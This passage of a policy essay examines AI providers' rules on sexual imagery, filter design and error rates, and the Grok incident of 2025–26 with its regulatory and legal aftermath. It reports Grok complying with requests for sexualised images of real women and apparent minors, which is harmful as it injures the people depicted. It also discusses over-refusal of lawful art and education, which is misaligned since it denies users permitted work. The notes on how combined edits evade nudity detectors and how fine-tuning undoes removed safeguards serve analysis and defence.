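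A ban on all nude images avoids that problem, because the software only has to detect nudity. But the company then refuses all 980,000 legitimate requests. A company that earns little from adult images may accept this, particularly if one scandal could cost it more than those customers bring in. The EU's requirement to install adequate safeguards makes a full ban even more attractive.

General-purpose products also have young users. SpaceXSI accepts customers from the age of 13 with a parent's permission, and OpenAI has separate rules on exposing minors to sexual content. A company that permits erotica for adults needs some way of checking age to keep it away from these users, which a complete ban on erotica would not require.

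Companies can write vaguer rules than legislatures can. A criminal law must give people fair notice of what could send them to prison, whereas someone who breaks a usage policy usually just loses an account. OpenAI can therefore prohibit "intimate content" without defining it, and let users appeal if they think the company has applied the rule wrongly. A vague rule is easier to apply to new kinds of abuse, but it leaves honest users unsure whether it covers images of underwear, costumes and nude art.

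### The objection from art, sex education and adult work

A ban on most sexual images will block many that harm nobody. An illustrator may need a nude figure for a book, a nurse may want a diagram for a lesson on contraception, and an adult performer may want to edit pictures of her own body. Read literally, Anthropic's ban on depicting sex acts covers a love scene in a serious novel. If the largest providers adopt similar rules, they can make lawful work much harder.

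Google's exceptions partly address this problem. Its guidelines for Gemini distinguish explicit depictions from other depictions of the body and take educational or artistic purpose into account, so the nurse's diagram should be acceptable. But in its usage policy, Google says only that it "may" make exceptions, so an artist cannot know in advance whether she will get one. The model also has to judge her purpose from a short request.

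Another reply is that people can take their work elsewhere. This is more convincing for an illustrator, who can draw the figure herself or use a different tool, than for someone the state has threatened with prison. It weakens as people come to depend on a few general-purpose assistants. Adult performers may be better served by a specialist service that verifies consent. Anthropic's policy does not exclude any line of business as such, so a performer may still use Claude for her accounts, but not for erotica.

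Some users object mainly to unpredictability. *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No. Stop Sterilizing Art*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, recalls that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, spoke in October 2025 of allowing erotica for adult users. But ChatGPT told the user who wrote the post that it would never allow explicit content again. A chatbot is a poor source on its maker's plans, so the answer proves little about OpenAI's policy. The user also asks what the company counts as erotica, which is a fair question that the current usage policies do not answer.

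The objection is stronger against some bans than others. Refusing to make fake nudes of real people protects them from a specific injury. A provider that bans all adult fiction cannot give that reason for most of what it refuses, so it has to rely on cost, its young audience or the sort of product it wants to sell. Those can be good business reasons, but they do not show that a picture of an invented adult is wrong, and a legislature should not treat a company's ban as evidence that it is.

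### Why the rule on minors is absolute

All four companies prohibit sexualising minors, and none limits the rule to real children. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* expressly includes fictional settings and roleplay. OpenAI's rule on CSAM applies "whether or not any portion is AI generated", and the company also prohibits sexual roleplay involving minors. SpaceXSI and Google use more general terms. The exceptions clause in Google's policy formally applies to the whole document, but Google could hardly use it to permit material that the criminal law forbids.

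These rules go further than US law, which protects some invented images from prosecution and, under *Anderegg*, protects the possession of obscene ones at home. That ruling would do little for a company that runs an image generator on its own servers, because a customer's right to possess an image at home does not give the company a right to supply it. The company makes the image and sends it to the customer, and federal law punishes both producing and distributing obscene images of minors.

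Permitting the invented images that remain lawful would also complicate reporting. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all commit to reporting suspected CSAM to the authorities or the national clearinghouse, so they would have to decide whether each realistic image showed an actual child, whether it was obscene and which country's law applied. A single ban avoids those decisions and keeps fictional cases out of the reports that investigators must examine.

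Consent, which lets OpenAI allow some intimate images of adults, cannot justify an exception for children either, because a child cannot validly consent to a sexual image.

The Supreme Court worried in 2002 that a broad ban would reach serious films and paintings, and a provider's ban could similarly reach a survivor's memoir or a training course for social workers. The wording of most of the policies reduces that risk. Anthropic prohibits content that would "fetishize or sexualize" minors, which does not cover a factual account of abuse or advice on preventing it. A provider can refuse all sexualised depictions and still discuss abuse.

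Apparent age is harder, because an invented person has no date of birth. Anthropic defines a minor as anyone under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction", but none of the four usage policies explains how to judge a fictional character who is supposedly an adult but looks younger. A provider that refuses whenever the appearance is in doubt will sometimes reject a lawful picture of a young-looking adult. The customer then goes without one picture, which is much less serious than the provider generating a sexual image of a child.

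## How AI products apply the rules and where they have failed

A written policy can forbid sexual images of people who have not consented, but the software that enforces it can check only text, images and account records. It can often detect nudity or a face in an uploaded photograph, but it can rarely establish consent and has almost no way to detect that an invented figure happens to look like a real woman.

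### The stages at which a product can act

The policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), from the European non-profit AI Forensics, distinguishes measures that shape a model before release from live filters on what people request and receive. Unlike a social network, which mostly removes pictures that already exist, an image generator can also prevent them from being made.

A developer can remove sexual images from the training data before release. The model then draws nudes badly, including lawful ones, but it may still have learnt a famous woman's face from ordinary photographs. The developer can also train the model to refuse some requests, or give it standing instructions in a system prompt. A refusal can depend on the name the user types, the content they ask for and the purpose they give, which the model usually cannot verify.

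Once the product is running, separate programs can check the typed request, the uploaded photograph and the finished picture. The upload is the best evidence that a real person is involved. The finished picture shows how much nudity there is and how real it looks. Comparing the two shows what the software added, which is the test under Minnesota's 2026 law.

A permission system is meant to supply the missing evidence of consent. A woman registers her face, proves with a live recording that it is hers, and chooses who may use it and for what. The company still needs a default for everyone who has not registered. Refusing every unregistered face would make an image editor useless for holiday snapshots, but refusal is the better default for intimate pictures, because otherwise the system protects only people who knew they had to sign up.

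Account sanctions are based on a user's requests over time. Thirty similar requests about the same colleague are strong evidence of the user's intent, even if any one of them would be too ambiguous to prove much.

| Stage | Legal elements it can observe | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | None in a particular case; it limits the content a model can draw | Who will ask for what |
| The model's refusal | Requested content, a named person, a stated purpose | Whether the user is telling the truth |
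| Request check | Requested content and a named person | Requests that are harmful only because of the attached photograph |
| Upload check | A real-looking face, apparent age, the source photograph | Who the person is and whether she agreed |
| Output check | Nudity, sexual activity, realism | Whether an invented face resembles someone |
| Permission system | Recorded consent | People who never registered |
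| Account sanctions | Repetition, as evidence of intent | First offences and new accounts |

No stage deals properly with case 4, in which an invented figure closely resembles a real woman. It makes most sense to handle this case after she complains, when she can supply her own photograph and the company can block further copies.

AI Forensics notes that X, the social network on which Grok operates, also checks for known intimate images by comparing digital fingerprints. This does not catch newly generated images.

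### An illustrative error rate

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose people request 10 million image edits and 1 percent of the requests, or 100,000, are for prohibited images. A filter blocks 99 percent of those and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the other 9.9 million. It misses 1,000 prohibited images and wrongly blocks 49,500 lawful edits, which make up a third of everything it blocks.

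Minnesota's maximum civil penalty is $500,000 per violation. If every miss were a violation and courts always imposed the maximum, the company would owe $500 million, or $50 per edit requested. Only some of the misses would have a connection with Minnesota. But if 2 percent of the edits did, with the same error rates, the company would owe $10 million on 200,000 edits, which is still $50 each. Few edits earn close to that much, so a company that expected the maximum would probably switch the feature off in the state.

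The company could also tighten the filter. Suppose a stricter version misses only 100 images but wrongly blocks 2 percent of lawful edits. The maximum penalty falls by $450 million, and the number of people refused a lawful edit rises to 198,000. The law doesn't penalize those refusals, so the company has a strong incentive to accept them.

The 99 percent figure also overstates the protection the filter provides, because people try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, a user who made 69 attempts would have an even chance of getting a prohibited picture. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why account sanctions matter. If the company suspends users after three blocked attempts, the chance of getting a picture before suspension falls to about 3 percent. The same rule would also suspend some innocent customers, since anyone who makes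 600 lawful edits can expect about three wrongful blocks.

One real detector did worse than the imaginary filter. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) used an openly available model that reads both text and images to search 50,041 public conversations in which Grok had produced a picture. The model flagged 2,643 conversations in which it judged that a user had requested an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, so about 42 percent of the flags were wrong. The model wrongly flagged about 2.3 percent of the conversations that were not confirmed cases, more than four times the imaginary filter's rate.

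The researchers wanted a sensitive first pass, so this does not measure the best filter a company could build. The disagreements among the researchers themselves are more worrying. When three of them labelled the same sample of 200 conversations, they sometimes differed over whether a picture showed a real person, whether the original and the result showed the same person, and whether a change made the picture more intimate. The legal definitions depend on the same questions, which using a better model will not settle.

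### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

What happened with Grok was easy to foresee. In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's own website for generating adult content, including full nudity. X users can also tag Grok's account in a reply, and the pictures it makes appear publicly in the same thread. On 29 December, according to The Independent, X offered users a feature for altering real photographs.

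Fontana and colleagues explain that someone who wanted a sexual fake used to need four steps: find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the picture in private and post it somewhere else. On X, a single public reply mentioning Grok replaced all four, often using a photograph that the woman pictured had posted herself. AI Forensics collected 50,000 requests from 25 December to 1 January and found that 95 percent of the mentions of Grok were replies to other people's posts. Plain requests worked, so users didn't have to get around any safeguard.

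Use of the feature rose sharply on 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between that day and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

The first public admission came from the chatbot, in a post on Grok's account quoted in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026): "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its makers are doing. On 3 January, Musk put the responsibility on users, who he said would suffer the same consequences as people who upload illegal content.

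X then made two changes. The first, around 8 January, limited image creation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified users then rose from 22 percent of the people generating images to virtually all of them, and it criticised X for charging for the feature instead of removing it. The criticism is fair, but the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, and paying users are easier to trace than anonymous ones.

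In mid-January, X announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis afterward but still produced pictures of women in some other revealing outfits. A rule based on the type of garment is easy to program but doesn't address the reason for the restriction. The block also did not extend to Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

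### Where the estimate of 3 million images comes from

The most quoted figure comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, which the British non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate published on 22 January 2026. Its researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. They used AI-assisted analysis to class 12,995 of the sampled images (65 percent) as sexualised, and 101 as sexualised images that probably showed children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, those shares give about 3 million sexualised images and about 23,000 that probably showed children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts.

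If the sample was properly random, chance could move the larger estimate by only about 30,000 either way. The smaller estimate is based on 101 images, so a reasonable range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. That range doesn't account for any mistakes the software made about age.

The definition of a sexual image matters more here than the sampling. Conger and colleagues report that the organisation counted an image as sexual if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The definition does not require a real person or a lack of consent, and Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would meet it. Many of the 3 million images would also fall below the federal threshold for nudity. The figure measures how much sexualised material Grok posted and is not a count of NCII.

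The same goes for the estimate about children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, refers to "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. This presents an estimate with a margin of error as a minimum and treats every picture in the category as illegal, although the definition includes swimwear. On the other hand, the study behind the estimate covered only what Grok posted on X, so it leaves out pictures that people made in the private app.

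Two other counts support the general picture. The New York Times had two AI models classify 525,000 images from the first week of January, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41 percent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, found people in minimal attire in 53 percent of more than 20,000 images. The shares differ because the two counts used different definitions and dates. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* reports 20,000 offending images, but that figure looks like the size of AI Forensics' whole sample.

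Even on the lowest estimate, the scale was unprecedented. Conger and colleagues compare it with one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok passed 43,000 within days, though many of the videos were surely more explicit than a bikini edit, since the forum was pornographic.

### What tests found after the changes

AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. The paywall may explain part of the fall, since it changed who was requesting images.

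To see what remained after both changes, Fontana and colleagues sampled about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. The 1,526 confirmed cases made up 3.05 percent of the conversations with a picture that they could analyse. Excluding the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person shown lowers the share to 2.94 percent. The researchers could not verify consent for any of the cases, so they relied on how users referred to the person in the picture.

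This 3 percent is not comparable with the earlier 65 percent because the later study counted a picture only if a user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery and Grok had complied. The researchers also have no earlier data of their own from which to measure a change. Their figure is not a failure rate either, because requests that Grok refused produced no picture to sample. It could reflect a few prohibited requests that nearly all succeeded, or a great many that the filters mostly stopped.

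Filters struggled because of the types of edit involved. Only 42 percent of the confirmed cases involved a request to remove clothing or increase nudity, and three quarters combined two or more kinds of change to the clothes, pose or surroundings. Each change can look innocent by itself, and a nudity detector may not flag the result. Swimwear, which X's announcement had singled out, accounted for about 5 percent. Fontana and colleagues conclude that a safeguard has to consider the original picture, the whole conversation and the result together.

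That is probably right for X's own rule, which covers revealing clothing. It also takes a company further from any statutory definition, because nobody can list in advance every combination of harmless edits that adds up to a sexual one. AI Forensics would go further. It argues in its brief that using software to remove a Muslim woman's hijab from her photograph does comparable harm, and a detector built to find nudity will not flag that.

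xAI seems to have missed an opportunity to sanction accounts. The confirmed cases came from 839 users, but 170 repeat requesters produced 56 percent of them, and nine people produced a fifth. By then, all of these users should have been paying subscribers. Suspending those nine people's accounts would not have required judging borderline pictures, though some of them would no doubt have opened new accounts. xAI does suspend accounts, but the study suggests it was slow to act against the most persistent users on X.

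Lists of famous faces would have helped less. The study classed about 24 percent of the people targeted as celebrities, 5 percent as politicians and 23 percent as private individuals. These figures are rough, because the software's labels matched those of human reviewers only 52 percent of the time, but a list of celebrities and politicians would still miss most of the people in the pictures.

*UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still produced sexualised images when users said outright that the people in them had not consented. A company can fairly argue that its software cannot detect whether someone has consented, but that defence fails when the user has said they did not.

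IBTimes UK reported in June that Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women. In September, *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that a Canadian child-protection centre had found that the chatbot was still generating banned content.

All of these tests check for images that a product should have refused to make. When a product refuses a request that the rules allow, known as over-refusal, it leaves nothing on a public website for researchers to collect. The closest figure for Grok is xAI's own, for the extra moderation in Minnesota, and it includes both correct and wrongful refusals. A fair evaluation would pair requests for the same edit of the same consenting adult, one within the rules and one outside them, and would also include medical diagrams, figure drawings and invented adults. A product that refused everything would get a perfect score on the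 existing tests but fail half of this one. Without such figures, a regulator can't tell whether a filter blocks only what the rules prohibit or also blocks much of what they allow.

### Investigations by regulators

Governments reacted within days. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and on 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On 12 January Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. California's attorney general opened another two days later.

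The British case has moved slowly. After X announced its block, Ofcom called it a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open, and the UK's Information Commissioner began another, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. A timeline by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that in February Ofcom decided xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, leaving only X under investigation. Ofcom then announced a behavioural audit, in which its researchers would test X and Grok using their own accounts.

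The gap comes from how the Online Safety Act describes services. The law firm Katten says the Act treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other user post, but doesn't cover some chatbots whose users can interact only with the chatbot itself. X's duties therefore cover a picture that Grok posts in a public thread, but may not cover the same picture in a private chat.

In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's handling of illegal content and complaints. It had found that some users who had not verified their age could reach pornography on X, and the company changed its systems in response. In the remaining case, Ofcom is now deciding whether X broke the law. If it believes X did, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one.

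The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was still pending in early December. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. One called the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok because it is part of X's service or a related system. The argument is strong because the harm arose from the connection between the two, with X supplying the photographs, the audience and the button for using Grok.

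AI Forensics says the same Act does not cover Grok's separate app and website, and warned that stricter enforcement against X would leave the same capability available elsewhere. The AI Act's ban on nudification systems, in force since 2 December, largely addresses that concern because it applies to the AI system wherever people use it. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best response when authorities have not vigorously enforced the old ones. Both points can be true, because the old rules could have made X assess Grok before the launch but did not cover the separate app.

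Understaffing may explain Grok's failures more than any gap in the law does. Vergnolle cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She compares that with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of the year.

### Lawsuits against xAI and against a user

Victims have sued in several courts. The Minnesota Attorney General lists a class action by five children who allege that Grok's image tool turned their photographs into CSAM; two suits by families in Arkansas; and one by a British member of parliament over fake images of her. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims.

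Another case concerns training data. In September a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged that Grok had used photographs of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*). Musk has denied being aware that Grok ever produced "any naked underage images". If the allegation about training is true, filters on requests or outputs cannot repair the failure. The allegation will be hard to prove without access to the company's records.

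On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under state consumer-protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies declined to use safeguards that most major developers had adopted, and that Grok's published system prompt told it to "assume good intent" and put few limits on sexual content. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that the state also calls X's January statements about its restrictions false or misleading, because users could still make such images through the separate app and website.

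Suing for deception avoids most of the problems of definition. Virginia does not have to show that any particular picture was realistic, intimate or non-consensual if it can show that the companies misdescribed their safeguards. It is asking for $2,500 per wilful violation, with the number of violations to be decided at trial, and an order against further violations. But this theory punishes the false statement more directly than the images, so a company that openly advertised having no safeguards would be harder to sue under it.

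The company, now called SpaceXSI, replied that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place in Grok. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes its statement that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it takes action against accounts and notifies the police. That statement describes people who break through a safeguard, but in the early weeks ordinary requests were enough to produce the images.

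xAI has also gone to court against a customer. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate CSAM, the first suit of its kind, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. The company's terms say users are responsible for what they generate, and a user who sets out to make illegal images obviously is. But his guilt does not settle whether the company should have stopped him. Under the EU's rules, both can be liable.

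### Openly released models

Most of these safeguards depend on a company's server. When a developer publishes a model's files, anyone can run the model on their own computer. The developer then can't see requests, uploads or outputs, and has no account to suspend. A developer can include a filter with the files, but users can leave it out. Only the first two stages remain, which are choosing the training data and training the model to refuse.

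Researchers have tried to strengthen those stages. Fontana and colleagues describe SafeGen, a 2024 method by Li and colleagues that reduces sexually explicit output by removing the relevant visual representations from the model. This suits open release better than an external filter because the protection is part of the model files. But it restricts sexual content regardless of consent, so the altered model will also be worse at generating nudes of invented adults. Someone with the skill and a few suitable pictures can also train the model further and restore some of what the developer removed.

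Unprotected models are already widely available. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, which found many models for depicting particular people without their consent on popular sharing sites. The test of Hugging Face's image tools showed that people do not need to run the software themselves. New laws have had little visible effect on the most committed users. Fontana and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, who followed three forums for making sexual fakes and found that a new US regulation did not suppress activity there.

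Safeguards on large commercial products can prevent a great deal of casual abuse, even though anyone they stop can switch to an open model. The Grok incident is good evidence of this. Open models and nudification sites had existed for years, yet the number of sexualised pictures on X jumped when a popular product removed the effort of finding a tool and an audience. Most people who typed a one-line reply on X would probably not have installed an image generator to get the same result.

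They will do much less to stop a determined offender who runs a model on his own computer. The remaining places to intervene are the sites that host models adapted to depict real people and the platforms where he posts the results. A hosting site can check things that the developer of a general model cannot, such as whether an uploaded model is named after a real woman or illustrated with sexual pictures of her. It can also ask for her consent before publishing the model. Removing the page later prevents new downloads from it but leaves the copies people already have.
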